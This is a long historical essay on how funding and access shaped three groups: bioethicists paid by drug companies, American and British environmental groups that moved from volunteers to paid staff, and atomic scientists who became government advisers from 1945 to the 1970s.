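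Lilly withdrew its annual gift of $25,000, citing the special issue and criticizing Healy's article in particular. Elliott says this was the center's largest annual corporate gift, but it was small compared with the center's budget. The editors had published the articles without regard to Lilly's reaction. Some bioethicists took this as proof that they could always resist such pressure. Others were troubled that editors had to choose between publishing articles and keeping a donor's money, because if enough editors face that choice, some will choose the money.

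A second episode made Healy famous. In November 2000 he gave a lecture at Toronto's Centre for Addiction and Mental Health, which had offered him a job, and said he worried that Prozac might lead some patients to suicide. The centre, which had received $1.5 million from Lilly, then withdrew the offer. Its officials denied that Lilly was involved and called his remarks "scientifically irresponsible". When Healy settled his legal dispute with the centre, he announced that drug companies had played no role. This episode is therefore much weaker evidence of company influence than Lilly's withdrawal of its gift, which the company explained in writing.

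James Coyne, in *Lessons in Conflict of Interest*, a 2005 rebuttal of Elliott, argued that Healy, who had been cast as a martyr, had undisclosed interests of his own. Healy had testified as an expert witness for families suing antidepressant makers, including Lilly. Coyne also documented Healy's ties to Pharmacia, which was marketing a rival drug. The *Hastings Center Report* had not told its readers about the court work. Its editor later told Coyne that the journal had no official conflict-of-interest policy at the time and that this case had prompted it to adopt one.

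In mid-2002, the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), an advocacy group that accepts no corporate or government money, reported that only one of 89 bioethics organizations had a policy on outside funding and conflicts of interest on its website. Only two of 53 bioethics journals had published rules requiring authors to disclose conflicts. CSPI would have missed unpublished rules, but outsiders could not have relied on those. The one organization with a public policy was the University of Pennsylvania's centre, so having a policy evidently did not mean taking little corporate money.

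### Elliott's argument

Elliott made his case in many articles over several years. Its main steps are these:

1. Bioethicists hold a position of trust. People let them teach, comment on the news and sit on review boards on the assumption that they have no financial stake in the answer.
2. Companies prefer to pay ethicists with influence, such as directors of centres, journal editors and members of national committees.
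3. Nobody can audit a moral judgement. If an accountant ignores false books, another accountant can find out. Ethicists disagree honestly and are free to change their minds, so an outsider cannot tell whether one of them did so for a reason or for a fee.
4. Money can affect judgement without any bargain. An ethicist may soften a criticism to keep a grant, or because she likes the people she advises and enjoys being useful to them.
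5. Payment is wrong even if it changes nothing. A police officer who takes money to ignore a speeding driver, and then writes the ticket anyway, has still taken a bribe.

Elliott concludes that people in such a role must not have a financial interest in neglecting its duties. The third step of his argument matters most, because it explains why the usual defence of paid experts fails here. Thomas Donaldson, who directed the ethics programme at the Wharton School, made this defence by comparing ethics consultants to outside auditors, whose need for a good reputation keeps them honest. But auditors' reputations depend on other people being able to discover their mistakes.

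Many critics thought disclosure would be enough. Elliott objected that ethicists rarely disclosed their ties in classrooms or on television, and that journals did not print the sums, so readers could not tell whether an ethicist had received a hundred dollars or hundreds of thousands. In a 2002 essay for the London Review of Books, he also argued that the problem was the buying of influence rather than secrecy, and that filling in disclosure forms would make the payments look normal.

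In a much-discussed 2003 article, Caplan and two colleagues argued that even small gifts from drug companies influence doctors, and they disclosed that Pfizer helped to fund their centre. *Ethics in the Discipline(s) of Bioethics* notes that they did not call for a ban on gifts. They may have held back out of scholarly caution or to avoid offending a sponsor, and the disclosure does not help readers decide which. Bioethics Today's *Pharma Owns Bioethics*, an unsigned reply to Elliott, dismissed the suspicion as absurd, arguing that no company would enjoy paying for a widely reported attack on its own marketing.

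Coyne agreed with Elliott that disclosure often fails, though for a different reason. Healy later published a statement listing sixteen companies, including Lilly, without indicating which ties were recent or large. Coyne thought a reader might assume that so many interests cancelled each other out. He wanted authors to explain the sponsor's part in designing, analysing and writing the work, and readers to judge the argument rather than the person. Explaining the sponsor's part would help with a study of patients, but less with an essay on ethics, because a sponsor can influence the essay's author without touching the text.

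### The replies

Defenders of consulting say that ethicists can improve a company's conduct only from inside, and that experienced people will do little of this work unpaid. *Ethics in the Discipline(s) of Bioethics* answers that senior academics often have more time for unpaid service than junior ones. It adds that if payment makes advice less reliable, a company that wants good advice should prefer not to pay for it. Elliott's friends told him they had stopped unethical practices at companies they advised, which may well be true, but confidentiality agreements kept them from giving examples. But Christianity Today's *Wanna Buy a Bioethicist?* (2001) reports that Glenn McGee of the University of Pennsylvania called such companies' boards "rubber stamps" after resigning from one.

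Another reply is that all money comes with conditions. Coyne cited a rule that barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using its injury-prevention funds to promote gun control. Bioethics Today pointed out that drug companies finance the medical schools that employ most bioethicists, including Elliott, and considered political money the greater danger. The Hastings Center's loss of a federal grant in 1975 supports part of this, and so does Elliott's experience on a psychiatric hospital's review board. He objected to trials that gave placebos to severely ill patients, but many of the other members ran such trials or worked under people who did, and the board kept approving them. So refusing corporate money does not by itself make an ethicist independent. Company money still differs in that the donor profits directly when the ethicist approves its product.

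Bioethics Today's *The Tuskegee University Bioethics Center Opens ... with Lilly Money* reported a case that is harder for critics of company funding to object to. The centre commemorates about 400 men whom government researchers, not a company, left untreated. Anyone who opposes all company funding has to explain why the university should have refused Lilly's money.

Defenders could also point to the guidelines on private consulting published in 2002 by a task force that the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities had set up with a sister society for health law. In a hostile account, Elliott says that the task force endorsed paid consulting without qualification, and even advertising by bioethicists. He adds that neither society endorsed the guidelines. Eight of the ten authors had done such consulting, and they declined to name their clients. The ten included Caplan, Zoloth of Geron's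 board, and Nancy Dubler, who advised the company DNA Sciences. People who have consulted may write more practical rules for it, but these authors could hardly settle whether bioethicists should consult for companies at all.

### Whether the money changed anyone's conclusions

By 2002, companies were paying many prominent bioethicists, and few organizations had published rules about it. Lilly had also shown that a donor might leave after criticism. It is much less certain that payment changed what bioethicists concluded. Coyne observed in 2005 that critics had no compelling example of a conflict of interest biasing the bioethics literature. Elliott's best evidence, in 2002, was that he had never read an industry-funded ethics article that criticized the industry funding it. The article on gifts, published the next year, was a counterexample.

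Companies may not need to corrupt bioethicists to get the advice they want, although the debate concentrated on corruption. Rasmussen (2006), in *Bioethics Consultation for Pharmaceutical Corporations*, thought outright fraud unlikely and worried more about "cherry picking". Bioethicists publish their views, so a company can read them and hire someone who already agrees. The consultant gives an honest opinion and may never learn why the company chose her. The biologist and entrepreneur Michael West said of ethical advice that "it all depends on who you pick" (from Elliott's book, quoted in Scientific American's *Reading "White Coat, Black Hat"*).

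This kind of selection could change the field without changing any ethicist's mind, because those whose views suit companies would gain more money, posts and a larger audience. It would also make the influence of payment harder to measure, since paid ethicists might favour industry more than unpaid ones do even if no payment had ever altered an opinion. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to compare what the same people wrote before and after companies began to pay them.

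## How environmental groups moved from volunteers to paid staff

Bioethicists depended on governments, foundations and companies because they had no mass membership to support them, but American environmentalists had members. John Muir founded the Sierra Club in 1892, and for about sixty years it did little besides exploring, enjoying and protecting public lands, as Karpf (2025) recounts in *Every generation gets to recreate the environmental movement*. Karpf studies social movements and sits on the club's board.

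Paid staff took over much of the work of environmental groups. New laws created technical work, and the groups hired lawyers, scientists and economists to do it. To cover monthly salaries, they also hired fundraisers and came to rely on members mainly for donations. Leaders then had to consider whether the aims they chose would keep donors, foundations and officials interested.

### The work that new laws created

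The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) began in 1967 with scientists who objected to the spraying of the insecticide DDT on Long Island. Graff (2001) gives an insider's account in *Development of a Leading Environmental NGO*. The founders, who included university professors and researchers at government laboratories, volunteered their expertise and sued local, state and federal authorities. Within six years, the federal government had banned most uses of DDT. EDF meanwhile gained thousands of small contributors, money from the Ford Foundation, and a paid staff of scientists, lawyers and economists.

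In the early 1970s Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act and the Endangered Species Act and rewrote the main laws on air and water pollution. Federal agencies now had to study the environmental effects of their projects, regulators had to write detailed rules, and environmental groups could often challenge the results in court. Tax law limited how much charities could lobby, which gave the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) another reason to sue. EDF's staff attacked the economic reasoning behind whole programmes of dams and power plants, while local protesters fought one project at a time.

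According to Graff, lawsuits rarely changed policy by themselves, and EDF's staff gradually spent more time negotiating. In 1989 the first Bush administration informally asked EDF to help design a cap-and-trade system for the sulfur emissions that cause acid rain. Under cap and trade, the government sets a falling limit on total emissions and lets companies buy and sell allowances within it. Congress adopted the plan in 1990, after more than a decade of deadlock. Graff reports that emissions then fell faster than expected, at about a tenth of the cost critics had predicted. Graff had reason to present EDF's work favorably, but volunteers with other jobs could hardly have done it.

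### How members became donors

The Sierra Club's Washington office had one full-time employee in 1970 and seventeen by the mid-1980s, according to The Nation's *Environmentalism Turns 16*. The club had indexed its 377,000 members by congressional district so it could direct letters to a particular senator or representative. Members still mattered in such campaigns, but mostly as people the staff could call on.

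The Institute for Social Ecology, which favours grassroots politics, put the combined budgets of the ten largest groups at less than $10 million in 1965, $218 million in 1985 and $514 million in 1990. Many groups raised money by direct mail and, in the institute's view, used each new disaster to recruit members whether or not they were doing anything useful about it.

Such income could fall quickly. *Environmental Groups Suffer Fate Of Big Business* (Shanoff, 1995) reported that long-time supporters were sending smaller cheques or drifting away. Foundation money was no more dependable. When grants and large gifts to the Missouri Coalition for the Environment fell sharply, its director halved its staff and budget, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Natural Selection*.

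Pat Munday, a Montana activist writing in High Country News, describes the same process in groups small enough for one person to watch all of it. One group brought ranchers and conservationists together to keep more water in a river for an endangered fish. Its part-time facilitator became full-time and got a secretary. The ranchers worried about weeds, and everyone readily supported a little work on them. The group then hired a full-time weed coordinator and put much of its energy into an annual fundraiser for herbicide and the coordinator's salary. When Munday last heard of it, the group was looking for a grant writer to keep everyone employed.

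A federal grant allowed another group to hire a technical expert, who ended up running the group from an office 80 miles away. The few members who disagreed with his agenda, including Munday, were shunned. Munday is a disappointed volunteer, and people in happier groups may have been less likely to write about their experience. In his account, though, nobody decided to abandon the fish. Each new employee solved a real problem, but having to pay them gave the group a reason to look for work that someone would fund.

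### Brower, Greenpeace and the question of control

In the Sierra Club's best-known internal fight, volunteer directors opposed David Brower, the club's first executive director and a paid employee. The fight does not fit a simple story of professionals pushing out volunteers. Brower fought dams with picture books and full-page newspaper advertisements. In 1966, after the club ran advertisements against dams in the Grand Canyon, the Internal Revenue Service revoked the tax status that had let donors deduct their gifts. The publicity helped bring in new members, but several directors, including the photographer Ansel Adams, accused Brower of spending recklessly and defying the board.

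Brower and the Sierra Club's board disagreed most bitterly about Diablo Canyon, on the California coast. The board had accepted a nuclear power plant there to spare some dunes elsewhere, and Brower campaigned against the deal. In 1969 his candidates lost the board election and he resigned. Michael McCloskey, a lawyer by training, replaced him and stayed until 1985, according to InfluenceWatch's *Sierra Club*, a profile from a site hostile to progressive groups.

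Brower founded Friends of the Earth the same year. *The environmental movement in Great Britain* (Rootes, 2013) explains that he wanted an organization that would work across national borders and on more than nature protection. He later fell out with its board too, partly over money, and left in 1986. Both boards had expected him to keep to a budget and accept their decisions.

Greenpeace began in Canada in 1971 as a group of volunteers who sailed towards an American nuclear test. Frustrated supporters of Friends of the Earth set up Greenpeace's British branch in 1977. They preferred blocking a nuclear plant's waste pipes to giving evidence at a public inquiry, and some of their scientific claims turned out to be wrong. Greenpeace International restructured the branch after mismanagement caused financial problems. By 1984 a small group of leaders controlled every campaign and did not answer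 to the growing number of supporters. Rootes notes that the branch also became more careful with evidence. In 1997 sixteen founding members of Greenpeace complained that the wider organization had become too bureaucratic and paid high salaries.

Friends of the Earth's British branch grew just as fast but became more decentralized, even as it added specialized departments. This shift came after its 250 local groups demanded more say in management and strategy in 1980 and joined with office staff to defeat the national leadership the next year.

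### Bosso's defence and Dowie's charge

*Environment, Inc.* (Bosso, 2005) reports that by the early 2000s, professional environmental organizations represented 11 million members and held $3.5 billion in assets. Christopher Bosso, a political scientist, studied about thirty national groups and used their annual reports and tax forms to judge their financial health. Bosso concluded that groups that had once fought the establishment had to become part of it for environmental policy to succeed. American politics favours groups that are always present, which is hard for volunteers when it means attending every hearing for ten years.

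The dates support only part of this claim. Congress passed its major environmental laws in the early 1970s, before most of the growth in budgets. *The impacts of environmental movements* (Rootes and Nulman, 2014) adds that the Clean Air Acts came out of Congress before there was a recognizable environmental movement. Large staffs therefore cannot explain why Congress passed these laws, though they may well explain how environmentalists defended them and got agencies to enforce them. Bosso also studied groups that had survived, so his evidence cannot show that every other course would have failed.

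In *Losing Ground* (1995), the journalist Mark Dowie accused the large groups of giving up confrontation for access in Washington and settling for compromises. The Institute for Social Ecology cites his finding that the 25 largest organizations received 70 percent of the roughly $3 billion that donors gave each year, while about 10,000 smaller groups shared the rest. These figures don't show that the smaller groups would have achieved more with the money. Rootes and Nulman explain that this is hard to settle because much lobbying happens out of sight and its effects are difficult to separate from those of other people and events.

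Activists in poor and minority communities made a different criticism in early 1990. The Gulf Coast Tenant Leadership Development Project, a New Orleans housing group that had begun fighting polluters in its members' neighbourhoods, joined others in a letter condemning the "whiteness" of the mainstream movement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race, Poverty Issues Grow Among Environmentalists*. That spring, the SouthWest Organizing Project in New Mexico sent another letter asking mainstream groups to stop working in communities of colour until people from those communities made up 35 to 40 percent of their staff. The Sierra Club and others invited the activists to meet their members and pledged to recruit more minority staff. In 2014 the sociologist Dorceta Taylor found that minorities still held no more than about 16 percent of posts in environmental organizations.

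The letters pointed to a drawback of how the groups had grown. A group that hires lawyers and scientists, and raises money by mail from people who can afford to give, is unlikely to employ many people who live next to a refinery.

### Partnerships with companies

The organizers of the first Earth Day, in 1970, denounced corporations. In 1990, companies helped fund the event, which Time called "a commercial mugging", according to an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. EDF began working with McDonald's that same year. After a joint study, McDonald's replaced its polystyrene boxes with paper wraps, and both organizations received good publicity.

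The article also reports a search of the websites of 69 of the largest American environmental groups, which found no ties to companies at 25 of them. The groups with ties had average budgets of $24.3 million, compared with $7.6 million for the rest. Christine MacDonald, a former media manager at Conservation International, accused groups of taking donations from oil, lumber and mining companies without holding them accountable for pollution. The difference in budgets fits her suspicion that groups are drawn by the money, but companies may instead prefer partners that are already large.

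Groups' aims also affected whether they had ties to business. Among groups that described their focus as conservation, 73 percent did, compared with 18 percent of those that worked on pollution control. A company can help protect a distant forest without changing how it operates, but pollution campaigners usually want it to change its operations.

### Earth First! and the value of having nothing to lose

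Dave Foreman had lobbied for the Wilderness Society before he and a few friends started Earth First! in 1980. They thought the established groups had become timid. Their followers blocked logging roads, sat in trees and sometimes sabotaged machinery, and they avoided building a formal organization.

A British dispute shows what they gained by this. In 1992 Friends of the Earth joined protests against a motorway through Twyford Down, a protected landscape near Winchester. The group then received an injunction that it could not defy without going bankrupt. Berny and Rootes (2018), in *Environmental NGOs at a crossroads?*, recount that it withdrew from direct action, which the mostly younger activists of Earth First! saw as a betrayal. Many Friends of the Earth members kept protesting as individuals, with their T-shirts turned inside out to hide the group's logo. Lawsuits still put environmental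 groups at financial risk. In February 2026 a North Dakota judge ruled that Greenpeace must pay $345 million to the pipeline company Energy Transfer, according to McDonnell (2026), in *The Sierra Club has a plan to fight Trump*.

Berny and Rootes describe activists without an organization as small circles of friends who feared police infiltration, burned out and rarely found successors. These radicals and the established groups therefore came to need each other. The established groups gave the radicals money, training and advice, and the radicals' protests attracted press coverage that helped lobbyists get a hearing. Sociologists call the more extreme wing of a movement its radical flank, and experiments have since tested whether it helps or harms the moderates.

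Some of the radicals eventually took up the methods of the groups they had rejected. Douglas Bevington's history of this period, summarized in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Book Review* (2011), follows activists who came out of Earth First! campaigns to save the spotted owl. They formed small organizations and sued to make the government enforce its own endangered species laws. Even people who disliked offices found that they could achieve more under the laws of the 1970s if they were able to litigate.

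### The climate bill of 2009–2010

After the success on acid rain, several large groups tried a similar method on climate change. EDF, the Nature Conservancy, the Natural Resources Defense Council, the World Resources Institute and the World Wildlife Fund joined BP America, Ford, General Motors, DuPont and other companies in the US Climate Action Partnership. They hoped that if environmentalists and businesses agreed on a cap-and-trade system for greenhouse gases, members of both parties would vote for it. This was an inside strategy, which seeks change through access to decision-makers rather than public pressure. The House of Representatives narrowly passed a cap-and-trade bill in June 2009, but Senate leaders gave up in July 2010 without holding a vote.

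Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, published the best-known diagnosis in 2013. She argued that the groups had misread American politics. Republican voters and politicians had turned against climate policy from about 2007, so business partners could no longer deliver Republican votes. The groups had also spent heavily on advertising but built little organization in the states to put pressure on wavering legislators. Supporters of health reform had built such a network, and their bill passed the same Congress. Skocpol recommended paying the revenue from emission permits to citizens as a dividend, to give them a reason to defend the law.

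Some critics thought she blamed the wrong people. The climate writer Joseph Romm put much more of the responsibility on President Obama, who had made health care his priority and, in Romm's view, never fought hard for the climate bill. Others pointed to the recession and to Senate rules that in practice required 60 votes out of 100. Karpf also says that, later in the movement's history, Republican elites turned against its cause, rather than environmentalists abandoning Republicans, and that there was no direct way back to the bipartisanship of the 1970s.

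These replies make it less likely that better organizing would have saved the bill, but they offer little support for the inside strategy. If Republican hostility defeated the bill, the partnership had based its plan on bipartisan agreement that no longer existed.

Britain had passed its Climate Change Act in 2008, and Rootes and Nulman give much of the credit to Friends of the Earth. The group drafted a bill, worked with politicians from every major party and asked supporters to write to their representatives. Eventually 412 of the 646 members of Parliament signed declarations of support, and the government accepted a target of cutting emissions by 80 percent by 2050. This was conventional lobbying, but the group could call on supporters in the constituencies, and the parties were already fairly sympathetic. American groups lacked that sympathy from the parties and, if Skocpol is right,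 had too little local support to call on.

### The dispute over the Sierra Club's wider mission

The Sierra Club combined a large staff with an older volunteer structure. It has chapters in every state, and its members elect the board from among the volunteer leaders. By 2023 it had about 800 employees. That year its managers announced layoffs to help close a projected $40 million shortfall, compared with total spending of $151 million in 2022. The New Republic's *What the Hell Is Going On at the Sierra Club?* reported that the staff union responded with two charges of unfair labour practices.

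In November 2025, David Fahrenthold and Claire Brown reported in the New York Times article *The Sierra Club Embraced Social Justice. Then It Tore Itself Apart* that the club had lost 60 percent of the four million members and supporters it counted in 2019. They argued that its leaders had taken up racial justice, labour rights, gay rights and immigrant rights during President Trump's first term, when donations were plentiful, and that the internal strife that followed had weakened the club. The law blog post *What the Hell Happened To The Sierra Club?* (2025) accepted this account and quoted a letter in which some of the club's managers described a "downward spiral". Critics of professionalization usually expect money to make a group's aims narrower and safer, but these critics complained that it had let the club's leaders widen them too far.

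The club's executive director disputed both the numbers and the explanation. Blackford (2025), in *Letter From Executive Director Loren Blackford on Recent NYT Coverage*, put the current total at 3.38 million members and supporters, a count that includes active email lists, but conceded that changes in method make comparisons difficult. She wrote that the club raised $20 million more in 2024 than in 2017, and that income in 2019 looked unusually high because it included gifts meant for several years. She also denied that 108 employees had ever worked only on equity. In February 2026, she told McDonnell that membership was rising again and that she would not retreat from social justice.

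Karpf accused the reporters of confusing the club's internal rules with its campaigns, which he said had continued. He blamed the pandemic for perhaps more than half of the club's internal trouble, because volunteer leaders stopped meeting in person, which they had relied on, and tight budgets then kept many meetings online. He also recalled that when the club took up the issue of pesticides in the 1960s, one director, Alexander Hildebrand, objected that it was diluting its focus. Hildebrand dismissed Rachel Carson, whose *Silent Spring* had alerted the public to the dangers of pesticides, as "some woman who is not a scientist". Karpf believes later events proved Hildebrand wrong.

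Karpf and Blackford both help to run the club, so neither is a neutral witness. The Hildebrand story shows that widening the mission is not always a mistake, but not that the recent widening was wise. Pesticides were killing the birds that many members wanted to protect, while the connection between conservation and police brutality is less direct. The pandemic, the wider agenda and the end of the donation boom came within a few years of each other, so their timing makes it hard to separate their effects. McDonnell reports that many other environmental groups have also had financial problems, as small donations dried up and the government cut funding. The layoffs and internal conflict are well documented, but their cause is still in dispute.

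### What became of the volunteers, the critics and the aims

Volunteers kept power in organizations whose rules gave it to them, such as the Sierra Club and the British branch of Friends of the Earth. EDF's board, by contrast, chooses its own members, according to High Country News' *Shake up greens inside the beltway*. Paid staff can also work alongside volunteers. In a survey of environmental groups in North Carolina, Andrews and Edwards (2011) found that groups with both reported more success at mobilizing people than groups with only one.

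Dissenters often left. Brower and Foreman founded new organizations, and Munday drifted from one local group to the next. Leaving was easier than it was in bioethics because nobody needs a credential or a hospital post to start an environmental group. New groups kept more radical views alive, but each departure removed critics from the organization they had wanted to change.

The evidence on whether these groups kept to their missions is mixed. EDF's move from lawsuits to negotiation looks like a change of tactics, since its staff had seen regulatory battles drag on for ten years and still wanted less pollution. The Montana group's turn from fish to weeds looks much more like drift, because the work grew along with the salaries it supported. Sierra Club members disagree about the club's aims, and Karpf asks who is entitled to decide them. The club's campaign to close coal plants still draws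 on both local volunteers and large donors. Michael Bloomberg was its main funder, and the club's chapters help it establish the right to sue in courts across the country. Blackford told McDonnell that the campaign would continue until the last plant is closed.

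## How atomic scientists became government advisers

Physicists who wanted to influence nuclear weapons policy needed secret information, whereas environmental groups worked mostly with public laws, open courts and publicly available facts. In exchange for sharing its secrets, the government required advisers to hold a security clearance, which officials could withdraw, and to keep their advice confidential. Officials also wanted technical arguments about what weapons could do, and had less patience with moral arguments about whether anyone should build them. In return, a small group of physicists could put their case to presidents, much as AI researchers in government institutes can now put theirs to ministers.

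### The scientists' lobby of 1945–1946

The movement began inside the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. James Franck, a refugee from Germany and Nobel laureate in physics, joined in 1942 on the condition that the highest levels of government would hear his views if the United States was ever in a position to use the bomb first. Franck had worked on Germany's poison gas programme in the First World War, and the physicist Niels Bohr had criticized him for it. Franck's grandson, the physicist Frank von Hippel, tells the story in *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019) and suspects that the criticism made Franck more careful the second time.

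In the spring of 1945, Franck and colleagues in Chicago warned that a surprise nuclear attack on Japan would lead to an arms race with the Soviet Union. They proposed demonstrating the bomb first. The proposal went to a panel of four senior scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, whose laboratory at Los Alamos had designed the bomb. The panel said it could think of no demonstration likely to affect Japan as much as the bombing of a city.

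Leo Szilard, another Chicago physicist, wanted to bypass the Army, which ran the project. *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* (Gronlund, 2023) recounts that in July 1945 Szilard and 68 others signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan. Franck insisted on official channels, telling Szilard, "Your way may be cleverer, but I think mine is wiser." The Army never delivered the petition. Szilard had expected it to be futile, but he wanted as many scientists as possible on record.

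After the war the scientists could campaign openly. They founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists, and a magazine, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In October 1945, members of Congress introduced the May-Johnson bill, which would have given control of atomic energy to a commission of soldiers and civilians and punished breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison. Oppenheimer supported the bill, but many other scientists thought it threatened their whole discipline (Garisto, 2021, *December 1945*). The Army had unintentionally helped them organize by gathering them at a few large sites, and they now debated the bill by telegram and telephone. By the end of the month, the four main sites had agreed to send representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week.

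Truman withdrew his support for the bill by the end of November. In December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for civilian control, which became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, counts the act as the scientists' one partial success. They had failed to prevent the use of the bomb, to share information about it with the Allies or to establish international control.

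The campaign for international control failed for fairly clear reasons. Oppenheimer was the main author of a 1946 government report that proposed it, and the United States took a version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations. *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*, from the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the Soviet Union wanted weapons of its own before it accepted a scheme that could leave the Americans with a monopoly. The scientists had no way to lobby Stalin as they could lobby senators. Some looked to world government as a bigger solution. Four scientists at Oak Ridge, another Manhattan Project site, wrote to 154 leaders in science, culture and politics asking for advice on how to establish one, and more than 100 replied, according to Inkstick's *Manhattan Project scientists believed the way we get out alive is world government*.

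Even the success at home was limited. The new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was civilian, but it made nuclear weapons and guarded its secrets. In 1969 it asked two biologists, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, to check a claim that fallout from weapons tests had killed 400,000 American infants. They put the number at about 4,000. The AEC suggested that they publish their criticism of the higher figure without their own estimate, and Gofman went to the newspapers.

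### The first advisers and the hydrogen bomb

Oppenheimer became chairman of the AEC's General Advisory Committee, whose members included the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi. In the autumn of 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, the committee advised against building a hydrogen bomb, which could be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. Its members objected on moral as well as technical grounds, since they thought such a weapon would mainly be useful for killing civilians. They also hoped American restraint would show the Soviet Union that the United States wanted to end the arms race.

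*Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* (Rigden, 2007) reports that Truman asked the scientists no questions. In January 1950, he announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. Rabi said he never forgave Truman. The scientists' committee had clearances, expertise and a unanimous opinion, but it could not make the president listen.

The committee's opponents were scientists too. Edward Teller, who did most to promote the hydrogen bomb, thought scientists had a duty to find out what was possible. The physicist Eugene Wigner argued that someone would have invented the bomb by 1960 even if Teller had never been born. If he was right, the committee was offering to give up a weapon that the Soviet Union would soon have. The political scientist Robert Gilpin called this disagreement the first major schism among the atomic scientists. He distinguished those who wanted enough weapons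 to contain the Soviet Union from those who thought the arms race had to continue until the political conflict behind it ended.

Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, published strategic and moral arguments against the hydrogen bomb in 1950. After Truman decided to develop it, Bethe spent his summers helping. Von Hippel, who later worked in Bethe's department, says Bethe wanted to be "on the inside". Bethe had more influence as an insider, but for years he did not criticize the arms race in public.

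### The Oppenheimer hearing

Oppenheimer's case showed advisers that they could lose their security clearances. The AEC suspended his in December 1953. Its letter of charges cited his opposition to the hydrogen bomb and his ties to communists before and during the war, most of which officials had known about for years. A three-man board heard the case in private in April and May 1954. Teller testified that he would feel safer if the country's vital interests were in other hands.

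The board found that Oppenheimer was loyal and had been discreet with secrets, but it voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. In June the AEC's commissioners upheld the result four to one. They based their decision on his character and associations rather than his opinions, but the charges against him had included his advice. Rigden writes that Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, designed the hearing to destroy Oppenheimer. In 2022 the US energy secretary vacated the decision because the AEC had not followed its own rules.

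Scientists kept advising the government after the hearing. Rabi and Bethe testified for Oppenheimer and later advised President Eisenhower. Bridger finds that many physicists of their generation disagreed with the campaign against Oppenheimer, but that as a group they did not come to resent their government deeply. They kept working through the available channels and trusted in persuasion. It is harder to know how many became more careful about what they said, because people who censor themselves rarely leave a record of it.

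### What access to Eisenhower bought

Truman had set up a Science Advisory Committee in 1951, but he never asked it for advice, and its members nearly resigned together. On 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Eleven days later the committee met Eisenhower, and its chairman, Rabi, asked for a scientific adviser in the White House. Rabi had become friends with Eisenhower when Eisenhower was president of Columbia University. Eisenhower soon appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The committee became the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), with direct access to Eisenhower.

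The most important early task of the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) was to advise Eisenhower on a nuclear test ban. In 1955 he had consulted Strauss, Teller and the physicist Ernest Lawrence, who all opposed a ban. In early 1958, Bethe led a panel that considered whether the United States could detect Soviet tests, how the two countries' weapons compared, and what a ban would do to the American weapons laboratories. Killian, Rabi and Bethe told Eisenhower that American weapons were better and that a ban would preserve that lead. PSAC recommended a halt to testing in principle, with one dissenting vote.

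Eisenhower ran out of time to negotiate a test ban after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960. President Kennedy completed the work with the 1963 treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground. PSAC deserves only part of the credit. Eisenhower already wanted a ban by 1957, and people outside government were demanding one. An American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific had spread fallout in 1954, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat calculated that officials had greatly understated the radioactivity. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling started an appeal for a complete ban, which 11,000 scientists signed within months. PSAC helped by giving Eisenhower technical answers to the officials in his own administration who opposed a ban.

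The advisers had asked whether a test ban was safe and advantageous, but not whether it was right to keep building the weapons. The treaty ended most of the fallout, but it allowed underground tests, which let the arms race continue.

### Garwin's testimony and the end of the committee

The Vietnam War put advisers in a worse position. George Kistiakowsky, who had succeeded Killian, opposed the war but helped plan an electronic barrier against North Vietnamese infiltration because he hoped it would shorten the fighting. Military leaders used his work to do what he had wanted to prevent. He and a few other disillusioned advisers resigned quietly.

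This discretion looked like complicity to younger physicists. Around 1969 Joel Primack, a graduate student at Stanford, asked his teacher Sidney Drell, a member of PSAC, why President Nixon's policies were so stupid if his advisers were so good. Drell answered that the advice was secret. Primack and von Hippel studied cases where secret advisory reports had later become public. They concluded that officials sometimes used advisory committees to make political decisions look scientific, and that advisers should go public if their advice was being misused. Officials reportedly told a PSAC panel that anyone inclined to follow that recommendation should resign.

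Richard Garwin, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb and divided his time between IBM and advising the government, was already speaking in public. In 1967 President Johnson approved Sentinel, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles, although the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) had told him that an effective defence was not feasible. Garwin and Hans Bethe argued against such systems in *Scientific American* in 1968. Under Nixon, Garwin served a second term on PSAC and also gave his views to Congress. He had led a confidential review of a supersonic airliner that the White House supported, and in 1970 he testified against the project. Congress stopped funding it the next year.

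Garwin's conduct angered Nixon, who abolished PSAC in early 1973. PSAC had also declined for other reasons. Rigden reports that it stopped working as a team as more social scientists, medical researchers and people from industry joined, and that presidents after Kennedy paid it less attention. But Rigden and Bridger both treat the public disagreements over missile defence and the airliner as the breaking point.

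Nixon's complaint was reasonable, since a president may stop consulting people who might campaign against his decisions. But the history of Sentinel suggests that keeping advice secret was worse, because Johnson could ignore PSAC's advice without answering it and outside critics could not cite it. Bridger finds that later advisers came more often from military and industrial work, were less independent, and frequently just approved what an administration wanted.

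### The channels outside government

Scientists had kept other channels open, including the *Bulletin*, where they could argue in print. In 1957 Rotblat and the philosopher Bertrand Russell founded the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, named after the Canadian village where the first one met. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War attended as individuals rather than as government representatives, so they could talk more freely. Some also advised their governments and could pass on ideas from the meetings.

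Protests at MIT in the late 1960s led to the Union of Concerned Scientists, which published technical criticism of weapons and nuclear power. Von Hippel learned from its example that people did not need to be famous to be heard, because scientists who had just finished their doctorates were influencing policy by taking their analyses to the press.

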